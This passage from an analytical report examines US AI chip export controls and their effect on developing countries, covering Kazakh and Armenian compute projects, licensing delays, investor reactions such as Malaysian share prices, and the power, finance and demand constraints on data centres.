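Kazakhstan had installed far less computing power than Armenia by late 2026, although its plans are larger. Its best-known machine is the national supercomputer, Alem.Cloud. The Astana Times' *Supercomputer With NVIDIA Chips Arrives in Kazakhstan* reports that the digital ministry announced its arrival on 19 May 2025, six days after Washington said it would not enforce the diffusion rule. The supercomputer was the first high-tech equipment that Kazakhstan exempted from import duty and value-added tax.

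NITEC's *National Supercomputer* lists 496 H200s in Alem.Cloud. They total 7.9 million TPP, which is 1% of the country allocation and 29% of one owner's annual exemption. The machine ranked 86th in the world in November 2025, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan entered the TOP 100 supercomputers in the world*. It is unclear whether the supplier had a licence under the older system or used the new exemption, which was legally in effect from 13 January 2025. Either way, a government could have built a machine like this every year without using any of its country's cap.

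The telephone company Kazakhtelecom has installed another 400 H200s and 480 B300s in Astana and Almaty, according to Время's *NVIDIA высоко оценила «Казахтелеком» за развитие ИИ-инфраструктуры* (2026). The B300s total about 26 million TPP, just under the exemption's annual limit, so Kazakhtelecom could have bought them in one year and the H200s in another without applying for a licence. It plans to add more than 2,000 chips in 2027, about half of them Rubins.

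Kazakhstan's reported $2 billion chip purchase is much less firm. In November 2025, OpenAI and Nvidia signed a memorandum with Kazakhstan's digital ministry and Freedom Holding, a Kazakh financial group. The International Trade Administration's *C5 1 Commercial Deal Zone Announcements* (2025), a US Commerce Department list of deals, describes the memorandum as covering "up to" $2 billion of chips. At the prices Patel and colleagues gave, $2 billion would buy about 1,600 million TPP, or two country allocations. But a memorandum does not oblige anyone to buy, and "up to" sets no minimum, so the agreement would not have used any of Kazakhstan's allocation without a firm order.

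Firebird's Kazakh project has gone further. *Kazakhstan signs $10bn AI deal with Nvidia-backed Firebird* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company signed agreements worth up to $10 billion in June 2026. The Government of Kazakhstan says the money will pay for 100,000 chips, including GB300s and Rubins, at Data Center Valley in the north-eastern city of Ekibastuz. About half the money is for the first phase, and the Times of Central Asia reports that the parties were still discussing how to spend the rest.

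In October, Nvidia announced that Firebird had received an American licence to send 45,000 Grace Blackwell chips to Kazakhstan. That family includes the GB200 and the faster GB300, so the total could be anywhere from 1,800 million to 2,700 million TPP. The upper figure is more likely, since the June plan named the GB300. Running 45,000 GB300s would take about 117 megawatts, which also fits the planned 125-megawatt data centre that Korzhumbayev describes in *NVIDIA Founder Says Kazakhstan Is Emerging as Part of Global AI Infrastructure*.

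| Kazakhstan | Stage in late 2026 | Million TPP | Country allocations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alem.Cloud (496 H200s) | Installed | 8 | 0.01 |
| Kazakhtelecom (400 H200s and 480 B300s) | Installed | 32 | 0.04 |
| Firebird (45,000 Grace Blackwells) | Licensed | 1,800–2,700 | 2.3–3.4 |
| Freedom Holding ($2 billion) | Memorandum | About 1,600 | 2 |
| Firebird (100,000 chips in total) | Planned | 6,000–14,000 | 7.6–17.7 |

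An export licence is firmer evidence than an announcement because a company has to tell American officials what it wants to ship and to whom. But a licence only gives permission to buy, and on current estimates the second Armenian phase and the first Kazakh phase will together cost at least $12 billion.

Construction is under way, and electricity is less of a constraint than in Armenia. The government says it has 300 megawatts available for the site and wants to reach 1 gigawatt, which would be less than a tenth of what Kazakhstan generates. Время reports that customers have reserved all 215 megawatts of the first phase and that a 50-megawatt data centre will open in the second quarter of 2027. Firebird expects to start selling computing time in the third quarter. In November, it signed preliminary agreements with two other companies for another 480 megawatts, according to ServerNews' *Firebird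 AI построит в Казахстане ИИ ЦОД мощностью 480 МВт* (2026).

As in Armenia, most of this computing power is for export. The Kazakh government expects at least $3 billion a year in export revenue, and Kazakhtelecom's head, Bagdat Musin, described the project as a way to sell Ekibastuz coal abroad in digital form. The chips Kazakh institutions have installed for their own use total about 40 million TPP, or 5% of the allocation.

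### A known cap or an uncertain licence

Firebird's three licences show that case-by-case licensing could be far more generous than the diffusion rule. Armenia has about three million people, and American officials approved more than three times as much computing power for it as the basic allocation would have allowed India.

Those approvals involved a great deal of diplomacy. Vance announced the second Armenian licence alongside the prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, who credited the memorandum the two governments had signed the previous August. A Kazakh deputy prime minister attended the opening at Hrazdan two months before Nvidia announced Kazakhstan's licence. Companies in Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan faced the same licensing requirement but could not count on similar support from the vice president.

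How long BIS took to process these applications is not public, because the companies have not said when they applied. The dates of public events give a rough idea.

| Project | Earlier event | Licence reported | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armenia, first phase | Nvidia announces the project, June 2025 | November 2025 | About 5 months |
| Armenia, second phase | First licence, November 2025 | February 2026 | Under 3 months |
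| Kazakhstan, Firebird | Agreements signed, June 2026 | October 2026 | About 4 months |
| United Arab Emirates, American projects | Agreement between governments, May 2025 | October 2025 | About 5 months |

The Emirati case comes from Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025). The UAE is rich, but it was under the same kind of licensing, and its first approvals went to American customers such as Oracle. If companies applied after these earlier events, BIS answered faster than the table suggests. All four cases also ended in approval and had strong political support. Companies seldom announce when BIS refuses them or they give up waiting, so the typical applicant may have done worse.

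A wait of four or five months matters less to a project of this size than to a small buyer. Nvidia says Firebird took just over six months to build the Hrazdan site, and a developer can plan the building and raise money while officials review the application. A university that wants one server before its grant runs out could lose the purchase because of the same wait. CSIS's argument is strongest for such a university, because the exemption would have spared it the wait and the risk of refusal, whatever its government's relations with Washington.

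The size of that benefit is uncertain, because the older system did not shut out small buyers. Kazakhtelecom obtained 880 chips, and FPT built a machine with about 1,000 in Vietnam. But both are large companies that can afford export lawyers, and the licensing process might have deterred a start-up.

### The arms-embargoed countries

The diffusion rule changed almost nothing for the countries in Tier 3. BIS already reviewed applications to export advanced AI chips to them under a presumption of denial, which CSIS describes as an automatic "no".

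BIS defined this group by American arms embargoes, so it includes the Democratic Republic of Congo, South Sudan, Haiti and Afghanistan as well as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which the United States sees as military threats. Washington imposed arms embargoes on most of the poor countries over civil wars, armed groups or human-rights abuses, and had no particular concern about their use of AI. Yemen, which is also very poor and at war, was in Tier 2 and would have had the same allocation as Switzerland.

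A server with eight H100s has a TPP of about 127,000, less than 0.5% of what one small buyer in Yemen could have imported each year without a licence. A university in Kinshasa would have needed a licence for the same server, and its application would have faced a presumption of denial. A Congolese company could not have avoided this by putting its chips in Kenya, because the controls also depended on where the company was headquartered.

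Few of these countries could have paid for or powered a data centre large enough to fill a country allocation, so at that scale money and electricity would have limited them before licensing did. But the presumption of denial applies even to a single chip, so the licence is what limits a hospital or university that can afford one server and a generator. The withdrawal of the diffusion rule in May 2025 did not help such buyers, and a higher cap would not have either.

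They can still use AI models over the internet or rent chips in another country. Few Congolese or Haitian companies would want to rent more than the November 2026 rules allow without a licence. But renting requires foreign currency and a reliable connection, and a hospital may be unwilling to send patient records abroad.

The list of embargoed countries changes with American foreign policy. The United States added Nicaragua in March 2024. In November 2025, the State Department lifted the arms embargo on Cambodia. BIS follows the State Department's embargo decisions, so Cambodian buyers should be able to apply for chips without a presumption of denial.

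## What the tiers signalled to investors

Most African buyers would have stayed far below their countries' caps, and so would the Mexican and Brazilian governments' supercomputers. But a cap that nobody reaches can still keep chips out of a country if it worries the people who finance data centres. A bank considering a loan for a site in Nairobi in 2025 would have cared whether BIS would still grant licences in 2027, and whether foreign tenants would rent space in a country that Washington had ranked below its allies, more than how much of Kenya's allocation was free that year.

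Testing a claim about investors' expectations requires evidence on whether anyone lent less, moved a project or abandoned one because of the rule, which chip counts cannot provide.

### How an unused cap could stop a project

Data-centre loans assume that tenants will move in quickly. CSIS warned that months of waiting for validated status could leave an owner with loan payments due and no rent. The owner would also have had to keep paying guards and maintenance staff.

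Suppose, for illustration, that a developer builds a 100-megawatt AI data centre for $1 billion, borrowing $700 million at 9% and putting in the other $300 million itself. The interest comes to $5.25 million a month, so a six-month wait costs $31.5 million, about a tenth of the developer's own money. If the developer expected to make $90 million on the project, about 17 months of waiting would cancel that profit. If a refusal meant losing the whole $300 million, a chance of refusal of about 23% would be enough to reduce the expected profit to zero.

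A lender could have seen such a risk even in a country that had used little of its allocation. Access was first come, first served, as CSIS notes, so one large order from a competitor could have used up the rest. Licences would have lasted one year, making it hard for the developer to secure chips before starting to build. A data-centre loan can also run well beyond 2027, the last year for which BIS had set a cap.

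Renting to an American hyperscaler instead would have protected the lender, though a local cloud company might have lost its space in the building. The argument is also weak for buyers without debt. A ministry that pays for a supercomputer from its own budget doesn't need to reassure a bank, and a university that buys 100 chips under the low-volume exemption doesn't need BIS's approval.

### What the companies said

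Microsoft made the claim about investors' confidence most directly. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote in *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* (February 2025) that Tier 2 status was undermining customers' confidence that they could buy the computing power they would need later. In May, he told a Senate committee that customers in Tier 2 countries "now fear restricted access to American AI technology" (Smith, 2025, *Winning the AI Race*).

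Microsoft sells cloud services to customers in Tier 2 countries, and the 7% limit would have restricted how much it could build for them. But the caps on local cloud companies would also have sent some of their business to Microsoft. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wanted to drop the caps and keep the security standards, which Microsoft could meet far more easily than a start-up in Jakarta. His complaint about the caps is a little more credible because Microsoft stood to gain from them. However, he named no customer that had cancelled anything, and he mentioned that Microsoft had just announced a $700 million expansion in Poland, which was also in Tier 2.

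Oracle used the strongest language. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president, had attacked a draft of the rule in December 2024. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025), he argued that validated status would "fundamentally change the economics of data center deployment" because companies had already built sites and made promises to customers without planning for American government security standards. A month later, in *America Last* (2025), he added that one control in FedRAMP High requires a data centre to be on US territory or under US jurisdiction. BIS would presumably have had to waive that control for foreign sites, or no ordinary foreign site could have qualified, but a lender reading the rule in February 2025 might still have wanted the waiver in writing.

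Glueck also argued that most countries would get no chips from validated American companies. He divided the 25% of its chips that a company could place in Tier 2 by the 7% it could place in any one country, and got about three and a half countries. That is the smallest number of countries that could use up a company's 25%, but the rule didn't require companies to concentrate their chips this way. If a company had a million H100s and spread 25% of them evenly over the 143 Tier 2 countries Glueck counted, each country would get about 1,700.

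Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) has a better version of the same argument. The think tank expected companies to concentrate on large markets such as India and Brazil, because the customers were there, and to leave most other countries with few chips. It also warned that scarcity would raise prices and that nobody could tell which companies would win validated status. Brookings had no chip sales to protect, but its analysis makes the position of poor countries look worse than it was because it leaves out the low-volume exemption and the country allocation, the two routes that most buyers there would have used.

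Nvidia's statement is the least useful of the four as evidence. On the day BIS announced the rule, Nvidia wrote that the rule was "already undercutting U.S. interests", although exporters did not have to comply for another 120 days. The company gave no example. It had a direct interest in selling more chips, and Fortune (2025) reports that it earned more abroad than in the United States. Oracle's interest was just as direct, given its plans in Malaysia.

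### The case that the rule reduced uncertainty

The rule's supporters could answer that investors in many countries already faced worse uncertainty. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) describes how G42, the Abu Dhabi group, waited through months of negotiation before Washington let it have chips. American officials wanted to replace such case-by-case deals with one authorisation that a company could keep using. CSIS, though critical of the rule overall, thought the United Arab Emirates would welcome the clarity.

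Under the rule, a bank could have looked up how many chips BIS would license to Kenya through 2027, and how many a validated company could own there in each quarter. Case-by-case licensing provides no such figures. A borrower with validated status could also have shown the bank an allowance that competitors could not use up. The Star's *YTL Power to benefit from US policy* (2025) reports that the Malaysian brokerage HLIB Research made a similar point about the utility arm of the conglomerate YTL, pointing investors to the large allowance that validated status would bring.

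That reassurance would have come only after approval. Patel and colleagues point out that a company that kept buying chips while waiting for BIS's decision would have risked being rejected after it had already exceeded the low-volume exemption or used up much of the country's allocation. If it had stopped buying while it waited, it would have had nothing to rent out.

The comparison with case-by-case licensing also applies only to countries whose buyers needed licences before 2025, such as Kazakhstan. Buyers in most developing countries had needed no licence, so a presumption of approval was worse for them than the earlier rules.

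Some proposals from the rule's supporters could have worried investors further. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sent to the Commerce Department in April, asked officials to keep the rule but lower the limit on purchases without a licence, because smugglers might exploit the exemption. In May, Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) suggested cutting that limit from 1,700 H100-equivalents a year to about 300, then doubling it annually for three years. A small cloud company in Ghana that had planned around the exemption could not have assumed it would last.

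Carnegie noted that the rule let governments negotiate larger caps but did not specify how a Tier 2 country could join Tier 1. It recommended a clearer path, partly so that the policy would not seem designed to exclude the Global South permanently. Anthropic likewise suggested letting countries with good security and export controls move up. Without such a path, a Tier 2 government could not tell investors what it would have to do to reach Tier 1.

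On larger projects, Anthropic argued in its comment that without controls, cheap energy and subsidies would draw AI data centres abroad. It saw the caps' help in keeping construction in the United States as a benefit of the rule. Anthropic had its own commercial interests, and *Silent Saboteurs*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, observes that developers of closed models gain if foreign challengers have less computing power. But Anthropic and Oracle both predicted that the caps would redirect investment, though they disagreed over whether Washington should want that.

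### Malaysian share prices in January 2025

Economists can test whether investors believed the warnings by running an event study on share prices. They estimate how a company's shares usually move with the local market, subtract that from how the shares moved when the news came out, and check whether the remainder is larger than the usual daily noise. The method works only if the news surprised investors and nothing else important happened at the same time, and neither was true in January 2025.

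YTL Power is the obvious company to examine because it was building data centres for Nvidia's chips in Malaysia. Sunway Construction (SunCon) is one of the builders whose shares had risen because of the data-centre boom.

| Date | News | Share prices |
|---|---|---|
| 24 May 2024 | Strong quarterly results | YTL Power down as much as 11.3% in one morning |
| 26 December 2024 | Oracle had criticised the draft rule a week earlier | YTL Power up 2.4%, at RM4.29 |
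| Mid-January 2025 | BIS publishes the rule | Sunway Construction down more than 10% |
| Late January 2025 | DeepSeek's R1 model and tariff threats | YTL Power down 6% in a day, Malaysian index down as much as 0.9% |
| Early February 2025 | Sell-off after R1 and a YTL warrant proposal | YTL Power's market value down RM10 billion since the start of the year |

Investors had plenty of warning before BIS published the rule. Glueck (2024) criticised the draft in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* on 19 December, and MIDA's *Malaysian tech firms to see limited impact* (2025) shows that analysts were discussing the planned curbs by 10 January. Share prices may therefore have reflected some of the effect before publication. If so, it was not large enough to stop YTL Power's shares from rising on 26 December, when The Star's *EPF ceases to be substantial shareholder in YTL Power after share disposal*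 (2024) reported that they had gained more than 66% that year.

The fall in Sunway Construction's shares is the clearest sign that the rule moved prices, because it came before the DeepSeek shock. But these shares were unusually prone to sharp falls. According to EdgeProp, foreign investors had been the largest buyers of Malaysian construction shares in the first days of January, which left prices vulnerable if those investors changed their minds. Such shares could also fall sharply without any American rule. Free Malaysia Today's *YTL Power’s AI-driven rally finally loses steam* (2024) reports that YTL Power lost up to 11.3% in a morning after announcing good results.

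Analysts disagreed about what the January fall meant. One told EdgeProp that company earnings might not change, but that investors would pay less for each ringgit of them. If investors went from paying 20 times a company's annual profit to paying 15 times, its shares would fall by a quarter even if its profits stayed the same. Such a drop would make sense if the rule had made future growth less certain. Another analyst expected the restrictions to slow Malaysia's push to become a data-centre hub, while others thought they would have almost no effect on builders.

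The Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a capable model that seemed cheap to build, on 20 January, a week after BIS announced the rule. Investors who had worried that YTL could not get enough Nvidia chips now had to consider that customers might not need so many. Nvidia lost about $600 billion of market value in one day, according to The Edge Malaysia's *YTL group is a casualty of AI selldown*. YTL Power fell 6% that week, according to The Edge Malaysia's *AI rout hits Malaysia stocks, Asian currencies slip on tariff worries* (2025). That was about five percentage points worse than the index and took the shares to a two-month low, so they had held up better in the two weeks after the rule than they did after DeepSeek.

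According to The Edge Malaysia's *Twists in the AI race*, YTL Power lost RM10 billion of market value between the start of the year and early February, more than any other Malaysian company in the AI boom. With about 8.2 billion shares at the late-December price of RM4.29, the company had been worth roughly RM35 billion, so the loss was around 28%. The one-day fall of 6% accounts for at most RM2 billion of that. The rest could reflect the chip rule, further selling over DeepSeek or a decision by YTL itself. In late January, its parent proposed giving shareholders one warrant for every five shares, up to 2.27 billion warrants in total (YTL Corp, 2025). Each warrant is a right to buy a new share later, which would reduce existing owners' portion of the company. The Edge Malaysia reports that this unexpected plan added to the selling.

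Even a clean result for YTL would be weak evidence on whether an unreached cap deters investment. Malaysia was the developing country most likely to exceed its cap, so investors had good reason to expect the limit itself to reduce YTL's business. A better test would use a data-centre company in a country far below its cap, such as Kenya. Airtel Africa, which is building a data centre near Nairobi, is publicly traded, but it earns most of its money from phone services, so its share price would barely reflect the effect.

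### Why the May withdrawal is a poor test

If the rule had depressed the shares of Malaysian data-centre companies, its withdrawal ought to have lifted them. But investors again knew much of the news in advance. By 8 May, five days before Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule, Carnegie was discussing what should replace it. Share prices were also still recovering from President Trump's worldwide tariffs in April, and on 12 May the United States and China agreed to suspend most of their new tariffs on each other. Malaysia exports a lot of electronics, so Malaysian shares could have risen that week for reasons unrelated to the chip caps.

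Malaysian investors also had reason to doubt that the rule's withdrawal was good news. Carnegie reported that officials seemed ready to impose separate controls on Malaysia and Thailand because of smuggling. Any change in YTL Power's share price would therefore have reflected both relief about the old cap and fear of a new restriction.

American chip policy was still hurting Malaysian shares two months after Washington dropped the caps. By July 2025, investors were worried about an American plan to restrict AI chip exports to Malaysia and a threatened 25% tariff, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia’s AI-led stock rally falters in face of trade risks* (2025). The local index had become the second-worst performer in Southeast Asia, after Thailand's.

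### Looking for a cancelled project

A delayed or cancelled data centre would be stronger evidence than share sales, because investors can sell shares in a company that goes on to build everything it planned. No developer of the large projects in India, Malaysia, Brazil, Mexico, Kenya or South Africa has publicly given the diffusion rule as its reason for cancelling or moving one. The best-known failure, at Olkaria in Kenya, came after the rule was withdrawn, and the companies and officials involved argued about guarantees and electricity.

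In January 2025, YTL Power's managing director, Yeoh Seok Hong, said he was confident that the rule would "not impact our rollout", partly because American hyperscalers were exempt (New Straits Times, 2025). In fact, the rule's percentage limits applied to them. YTL had set aside 100 of the 500 megawatts planned at its Kulai site for AI and expected to open the first 20 by the middle of the year. The company's shares were falling, which gave Yeoh a reason to sound confident, so his statement is also weak evidence.

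HLIB Research suggested that the rule could have lengthened the project. In its scenario, YTL would develop the 100 megawatts over four or five years, and the Malaysian government could help the company get chips through an agreement with Washington. YTL did not announce such a change.

The lack of named cancellations is more significant in the case of the companies that were lobbying against the rule. Microsoft and Oracle had spent months trying to persuade Washington that the caps were doing damage. Their best example would have been a customer in India or Indonesia that had dropped a project, but neither company cited one in its main public statements. Some customers may have wanted confidentiality, but widespread cancellations would probably have left some public evidence.

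Smaller effects would be much harder to see. A bank rarely announces that it has refused a loan, and a foreign company that leaves Ghana off its list of possible sites may never tell anyone in Ghana. Four months was also a short time for lenders to change their plans, especially when they could wait to see what the new president would do. CSIS thought the Trump administration would probably keep the rule and expand it, while The Star, reporting HLIB's advice, warned that Trump might relax it.

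Patel and colleagues predicted that American hyperscalers would become somewhat less willing to build very large sites abroad, and that developers would move some projects to Tier 1 countries. CSIS expected Australia to gain most from this because it had cheap energy and landlords used to serving hyperscalers. Neither identified a project that had moved, and both wrote within weeks of the rule's publication.

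### Commitments before and after the withdrawal

Companies did make new commitments in developing countries while the rule was pending. Cassava announced its five-country African network in March 2025, and Viettel began building its large Vietnamese data centre in April. Cassava's is the stronger evidence because its single low-volume allowance would have been so tight. But Cassava was putting in its own capital first, so its order shows that an owner was willing to take the risk, not that a bank was willing to lend.

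Much larger commitments came later.

| Date | Project | Size | Would the chips have used a country allocation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Cassava, five African countries | Up to $720 million | Yes, beyond the exemption, unless validated |
| October 2025 | Google, India | $15 billion | No, with universal status |
| December 2025 | Microsoft, India | $17.5 billion | No, with universal status |
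| June 2026 | Firebird, Kazakhstan | Up to $10 billion | Yes, unless validated |
| August 2026 | AM Intelligence, India | About 9,000 Rubins | Yes, unless validated |

Google and Microsoft's plans for India are together worth about 45 times as much as Cassava's. That difference should not be credited to the rule's withdrawal, because companies were spending more on AI almost everywhere, and plans of a size that was unusual in early 2025 were common a year later. Google and Microsoft also had the best access to chips under the rule, so their spending is poor evidence that the country caps had been holding investment back.

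It would be fairer to compare growth in Tier 2 developing countries with growth in Tier 1 countries, where companies faced no caps before or after May 2025. If commitments tripled in both groups, the boom alone could explain the growth. If they tripled in Tier 1 but quadrupled in India, Brazil and Kenya, the withdrawal might explain the extra growth, but so might other causes. Patel and colleagues describe how shortages of electricity and equipment in the United States were already pushing developers to look abroad, which could have sent more projects to Brazil whether or not it had a cap.

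The comparison would be more convincing if it separated companies by owner as well as by country. If the ranking had deterred lenders, locally owned companies without validated status should have gained most when Washington withdrew the ranking. AM Intelligence's order in India fits that pattern, but it came 15 months after the withdrawal and was for Rubin, a chip that Nvidia was not yet selling in May 2025. The delay may reflect the time needed to plan the project and wait for the chip.

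### Uncertainty after the withdrawal

Carnegie warned in May 2025 that replacing the rule with separate deals could make matters worse. American officials might have to run dozens of negotiations and decide thousands of licence applications with too few staff, and a backlog could block exports they had not meant to restrict.

That did not happen to Kenya, India or Mexico, because exporters needed no licence for most buyers there. Countries under the older licensing rules did better than Carnegie feared, at least on projects with political support, such as Firebird's. Once BIS grants a licence, a lender knows how many chips the borrower may receive. Uncertainty mainly affects companies that are still waiting for a licence or lack political support.

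Large companies can also manage that uncertainty more cheaply. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Oracle Helping Handle Chip Export Controls* (2025) quotes OpenAI's head of infrastructure calling Oracle a "one-stop-shop for any country" because it was helping with chip export controls as OpenAI expanded abroad. A new data-centre company in Indonesia has to pay for similar advice from the budget of one project.

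Malaysia's own export permits were a further complication for investors there. The government introduced them to protect American controls, but Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* notes that they cover advanced AI chips from any country.

In March 2026, reports of draft rules for worldwide licensing gave lenders a new reason to hesitate. An investor in Nairobi could no longer look up an allocation, and could not be sure that Kenya would remain free of licensing. By July, Brad Smith, who had campaigned against the caps, was complaining to Fortune (2026) that "without rules, businesses can't plan". He was talking about American restrictions on access to AI models, not chips, but a company deciding where to build a data centre faces the same difficulty.

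The November 2026 rules set no cap for India, Mexico or Kenya, but they imposed the licensing that Carnegie had expected on Malaysia and Thailand. Carnegie had also predicted that controls in Southeast Asia would push smugglers to other regions, possibly including India or Latin America, and that Washington would then extend its restrictions again. A lender in India therefore has to consider the possibility of future restrictions, even though the new licensing does not cover India.

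## Electricity, price and finance as limits on compute

Developing countries had little of the world's computing power before any cap could have applied to them. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) finds that high-income countries had 97% of the capacity of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers as of June 2025. Low- and middle-income countries other than China had 1%, although 65% of the world's people live in them. They had a larger share, 16%, of the capacity in data centres that rent space to several customers.

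The diffusion rule cannot have caused this, because exporters never had to comply with it. But the figures do not show what the cause was, or whether the same obstacle would still have been the first limit as demand grew. The World Bank lists likely causes including the price of chips, unreliable electricity, scarce capital, weak local demand and a shortage of skilled staff. It calls its figures indicative, since companies rarely reveal how many AI chips they own.

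### Electricity and the wait for a connection

The International Energy Agency's *Understanding the energy-AI nexus* reports that developing economies outside China have over two-thirds of the world's people, under a third of its electricity generation and less than 10% of its data-centre capacity. Their share of data-centre capacity is far below their share of electricity generation, so a shortage of power stations can explain only part of their lack of data centres.

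Data centres need reliable electricity as well as enough of it. Where power cuts are frequent, operators have to pay for expensive backup systems, and the IEA notes that many businesses find it easier to use servers abroad. Without backup, a cluster with a two-hour power cut every day would lose 8% of the hours it could sell, while its loan payments stayed the same.

A company can generate its own power, but it needs spare capacity. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that a data centre running on its own gas-fired power needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses. A country allocation of GB300s, which draws about 34 megawatts, would therefore need 44 to 58 megawatts of generators. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and the agency doubts that buying them is faster than waiting for grid power.

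*Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a presentation for the IEA, shows grid connections, transformers and new transmission lines among the bottlenecks for data centres, on a timeline that runs to six years. The diffusion rule set caps for only three years, so they would never have limited a developer who applied for a connection in January 2025 and waited four years. Waits for a connection vary widely between countries, though, and Malaysia's utility can now connect a data centre in 12 months.

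A national power shortage is also a poor guide to whether a country could have reached its cap. The Tony Blair Institute lists India, Brazil, Malaysia and Thailand among countries whose energy systems are already struggling with growing demand. Yet companies in India and Malaysia have ordered or installed more chips than an allocation would have covered. In a country the size of India, one company can find 34 megawatts even when the national grid is short of power, though finding a gigawatt is much harder. In Chad, which the institute lists among countries with underdeveloped grids, even 34 megawatts could be out of reach.

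### Borrowing the money for a full allocation

The World Bank puts the price of one Nvidia Blackwell chip, the generation that includes the B200 and GB300, at $30,000 to $40,000. Buyers also face a shortage of the fast memory used in AI chips. The IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027, which would have covered the rest of the rule's three years.

Few companies in developing countries could pay for 50,000 H100s from savings. CSIS estimates that the chips would cost $1.25 billion. A company that borrowed this amount and repaid it in five equal yearly instalments would pay about $305 million a year at 7% interest and $373 million at 15%. Over the whole loan, the higher rate would cost an extra $340 million.

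The chips also need servers, a building, electricity and staff. The next table adds 30% of the chip price for other equipment, as Malagon and colleagues did for Brazil and Mexico, and a $700 million building repaid over 15 years. The electricity price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and the $50 million for staff and repairs are assumptions.

| Yearly cost of 49,901 H100s | At 7% interest | At 15% interest |
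|---|---|---|
| Chips | $305 million | $373 million |
| Servers and networking | $91 million | $112 million |
| Building | $77 million | $120 million |
| Electricity | $80 million | $80 million |
| Staff, repairs and internet connections | $50 million | $50 million |
| Total | $603 million | $735 million |

The higher interest rate adds $132 million a year to costs compared with the lower one, which is more than the entire electricity bill. A government that wants to attract a data centre might therefore do more by reducing the risk to lenders than by halving the price of power.

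Import duty matters less but is still substantial. At Brazil's 16% rate, the duty on the chips and other equipment would be $260 million. Borrowing to pay it as well would add $63 million to $78 million a year, about a tenth of the total cost.

The company has to rent out its chips to pay these bills. If customers used every chip for every hour of the year, it would sell 437 million chip-hours. Rental prices vary so much that it might need to sell only a fifth of those hours, or might not cover the bills even by selling all of them.

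| Rent per H100 per hour | Use needed to repay the chip loan alone (7% / 15%) | Use needed to cover all costs (7% / 15%) |
|---|---|---|
| $1.48, the lowest bid for India's public pool | 47% / 58% | 93% / 114% |
| $4, roughly the Indian market price at the time | 17% / 21% | 34% / 42% |
| $7.32, the global average reported in May 2026 | 10% / 12% | 19% / 23% |

At the Indian government's price, a company paying 15% would lose money even if its chips were never idle. At $4 an hour, it could leave more than half of them idle and still break even. The World Bank quotes a higher price of $98 an hour for an Amazon machine with eight H100s, or about $12 per chip. That is Amazon's list price, and a new operator without its software and reputation would probably have to charge less.

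A new data centre might reasonably hope to sell 60% of its hours once it has found its main customers. To break even, it would then need to charge $2.30 per chip-hour if it borrowed at 7%, or $2.80 if it borrowed at 15%. If it sold only 30% of its hours, it would need to charge $4.60 at 7% interest or $5.60 at 15%, so it would lose money at the Indian price of $4.

The calculation assumes that rents stay the same for five years, but they may fall as faster chips arrive. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the cost of AI hardware falls by about 30% a year. If rents fell as quickly from a starting price of $4, a chip would earn 96 cents an hour in the fifth year. Even with every chip in use, the company would then take in $420 million, too little to cover that year's costs at either interest rate. It would have to save money from the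 early years, when rents were higher. The $7.32 average for H100s in 2026, when the chip was already two generations old, suggests that shortages can slow such a decline.

### Too few paying customers and engineers

Cloud services are a useful test of demand, because a bank in Nigeria or Bangladesh could buy them from abroad without an export licence. According to the World Bank, high-income countries bought 84% of the cloud and data-storage services that the United States exported in 2023, lower-middle-income countries bought about 2%, and low-income countries bought almost none. The World Bank warns that trade statistics miss much of this business, since cloud companies often sell through foreign subsidiaries. But the gap is so large that better statistics would be unlikely to close it.

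The World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025) reports that over 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 came from middle-income countries, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Vietnam. But an Indonesian student using ChatGPT for free brings no income to a data centre in Jakarta. A local operator needs customers who will pay for computing power inside the country, such as banks, hospitals and government departments. In some countries, old procurement rules prevent government departments from buying cloud services.

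A shortage of skilled staff can limit the use of computing power even when it is free. Large cloud companies give free credits to start-ups and researchers, but the World Bank says these often go unused in developing countries, mainly because too few people know how to set up and manage the systems. A higher chip cap would not help a university that has credits but no engineer. Training more engineers might help, although some would then leave for better-paid jobs abroad.

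International investors seem to agree about where AI projects will be profitable. UNCTAD, the United Nations agency for trade and development, groups AI infrastructure with semiconductors, critical minerals and a few other "strategic" industries. Low- and lower-middle-income countries received about 10% of new foreign investment projects in this group by value between 2020 and 2025, compared with more than 20% in other industries, according to UNCTAD's *World Investment Report 2026* (2026). Subsidies in rich countries account for some of the difference. According to the report's overview, the value of new digital infrastructure projects rose by over 80% in 2025, so money was plentiful for projects that investors trusted.

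### Yu's argument about loan contracts

David Yu, who teaches finance at New York University and has spent over two decades financing aircraft and other expensive assets, thinks the debate about chips has neglected financing. In *The AI Race Beyond Chips* (2026), he argues that an export licence only permits a company to build, and that financing contracts then determine whether it does and who controls the result.

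He worries most about loans that outlast the customers' contracts. Suppose a data centre borrows for five years but its largest tenant signs for two. From the third year, repayment depends on the data centre finding another tenant, at whatever rent the older chips can then earn. A lender who foresees this may refuse the loan, demand a government guarantee or charge more interest.

A company that borrows dollars at 7% to buy chips but earns its income in local money also takes on currency risk. If the local currency loses 8% of its dollar value every year, the fifth annual instalment costs 52% more in local money than at the original exchange rate. Yu describes how two Singaporean banks and Indonesia's state investment fund avoided much of this risk by arranging a 6.7 trillion rupiah ($378 million) loan for a data-centre campus developed by DayOne. He contrasts it with the stalled project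 in Kenya, where the parties could not agree on who would guarantee the income.

He says Africa does not lack savings, citing an estimate by the Africa Finance Corporation, a development lender, that African institutions hold more than $2 trillion. Much of it is in government bonds and other safe assets because few infrastructure projects offer the dependable power and creditworthy customers that a pension fund needs.

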